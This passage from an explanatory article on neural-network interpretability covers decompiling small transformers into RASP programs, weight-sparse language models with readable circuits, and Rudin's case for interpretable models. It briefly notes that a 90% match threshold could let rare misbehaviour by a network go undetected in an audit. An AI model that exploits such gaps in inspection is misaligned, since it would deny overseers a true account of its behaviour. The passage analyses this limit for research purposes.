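| 4 | 20,000 | 16,161,616 | 40,000 | 16,201,616 |

The second stage prunes the program, using a training procedure to find inputs and lines that it can remove without changing the output much. The procedure starts with groups of lines so that it never has to write out all 16 million. Where possible, the method then replaces the learned grids of numbers with simple named operations, such as "the two letters are equal".

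Both networks in the table had learned to find the most frequent character in a string, and pruning reduced each to a three-line program. The program calculates each letter's share of the letters seen so far, which for "abbcb" gives 0.2 for a, 0.6 for b and 0.2 for c, and outputs the letter with the highest share. For each number in a list, a program recovered from a network that sorts numbers finds the larger ones and gives the most weight to the smallest of them, so in the list 10, 15, 4, 9, the number 4 leads to 9. One step of the sorting program matched none of the named operations, so Huang and colleagues worked out what it does by feeding it sample inputs.

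### What a 90% match means

Huang and colleagues call a decompilation successful if the program *matches* the network on at least 90% of test inputs. A program matches the network on an input if both have the same top prediction at every position that counts. The measure does not use the correct answers, so a faithful program also has to reproduce the network's mistakes.

The 90% threshold allows a program to differ from its network on up to one input in ten. This is enough to learn a network's main method, but too loose for an audit. If a network misbehaved on one string in a thousand, a program that lacked only that behaviour would still match the network on 99.9% of strings, and pruning would tend to remove any lines that reproduced it.

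The method worked only on networks that could handle longer inputs than they were trained on. Huang and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. Networks handled the longer strings on eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, and the method decompiled those networks but failed on the other three tasks. On 17 tasks involving formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules, such as properly nested brackets), networks handled the longer strings on 14. The method succeeded on nine of those 14 and failed on all three tasks where networks couldn't handle the longer strings.

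A short program applies the same steps to a string of any length, so a network that has learned such steps should keep working on longer strings. A network that relies on many narrow shortcuts has no short program to recover. The test also includes strings on which such a network fails, and a program would have to reproduce those errors to match it. When Huang and colleagues required a match only on the training lengths, they could decompile some but not all of these networks.

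A program that matches a network may not be the only good description of it. Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP programs that each decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers first, and two look for duplicates. Sun and Toneva also cite earlier work showing that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits.

All of these networks were small, and each learned one artificial task. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be expressed as a simple RASP program, because its training text is so varied. They suspect, though, that language models may contain short programs for particular jobs.

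### Training a network to be legible

Another option is to train a network so that less of it needs untangling. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore connected to only a few others, which discouraged the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

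The team then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they looked for the smallest *circuit*, the set of connected parts that can do the task while everything else stays frozen at its average value. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections, few enough to write out:

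> 1. At each token, detect whether it is an opening quotation mark.
> 2. Record whether the mark is single or double.
> 3. At the end, look back to the detected mark and copy its type.

When Gao and colleagues removed the circuit and kept the rest of the network, performance collapsed, so the network really uses it.

Researchers also used a circuit to predict an error. In Python, nested lists close with two brackets and flat lists with one. One model judges nesting by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, and one averages 0.1. Two among 40 tokens average only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. It made this mistake on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

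The two examples are among the clearest. Each circuit that Gao and colleagues interpreted by hand took about a day of work, and they could only partly explain a third circuit, which tracks the type of a variable. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) measured how much of a sparse model people can explain one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short Python function to predict those places, for example by checking whether the token is a number from 200 to 299. The function passed if restoring the weight only where the function applied undid at least three quarters of the damage,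 and restoring it everywhere else undid at most a quarter. The function also had to work on fresh text.

By this test, 15% of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a reliable explanation, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. In a fairer comparison between two models of the same design, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. So most of the non-zero weights lack a simple explanation of this kind, even in a network designed to be readable.

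Gao and colleagues also estimate that the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as ordinary models of similar ability. The method stops giving clean circuits beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and a year later *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed both problems. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tries a different restriction, letting only the few most active neurons pass on a signal. It found that making a model moderately wider can make up for extreme sparsity of this kind.

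Another way around this problem is to train a sparse model alongside an existing one, with translators that convert activations between the two. In an early test, Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for whether a quote is single or double and translated the change into the existing model. That model became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quote.

### Do readable models have to be less accurate?

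Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that the trade-off between accuracy and readability is largely a myth. Her claim concerns data whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of previous offences. Her best-known example is a model that predicts a person will be arrested again within two years if they are a man aged 18 to 20, are aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or have more than three previous offences. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used and whose formula is secret.

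Rudin's explanation is that many different models usually fit a limited set of data about equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one of them is readable. The same underspecification led ALVINN to steer by the grass, but here it lets people choose a model they can read.

The flight trees, Flash Fill and the three-line character counter all fit Rudin's argument, since their inputs arrive as named quantities or symbols. Huang and colleagues also found that, among their small networks, the ones that handled longer inputs were the readable ones. The robot programs support her less clearly. ENCORE's programs beat π0.5 by a wide margin on altered tasks, but Kuroki and colleagues' programs only matched the networks when the simulator named every object. On camera images alone, their success fell by about two thirds. When a robot program calls a vision network to identify objects, the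 system as a whole is no longer readable in Rudin's sense.

So far, the main drawback of readable language models is the extra computation they need. Gao and colleagues' models got worse at predicting text when they were made sparser with the total number of weights fixed. Making the models larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed made them both more accurate and easier to interpret. A small team can use one computer to search for a readable rule that predicts re-arrest, but nobody is likely to train a leading language model with sparse weights, because it would take 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation.

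Rudin also objected to explaining an opaque model after the fact, because an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell when. Her objection applies to the 90% threshold for decompiled programs. But if the recovered program is short, people can run it instead of the network. The character counter is three lines that compare how often each letter occurs, so if it disagrees with the network about a string, the network is probably wrong.
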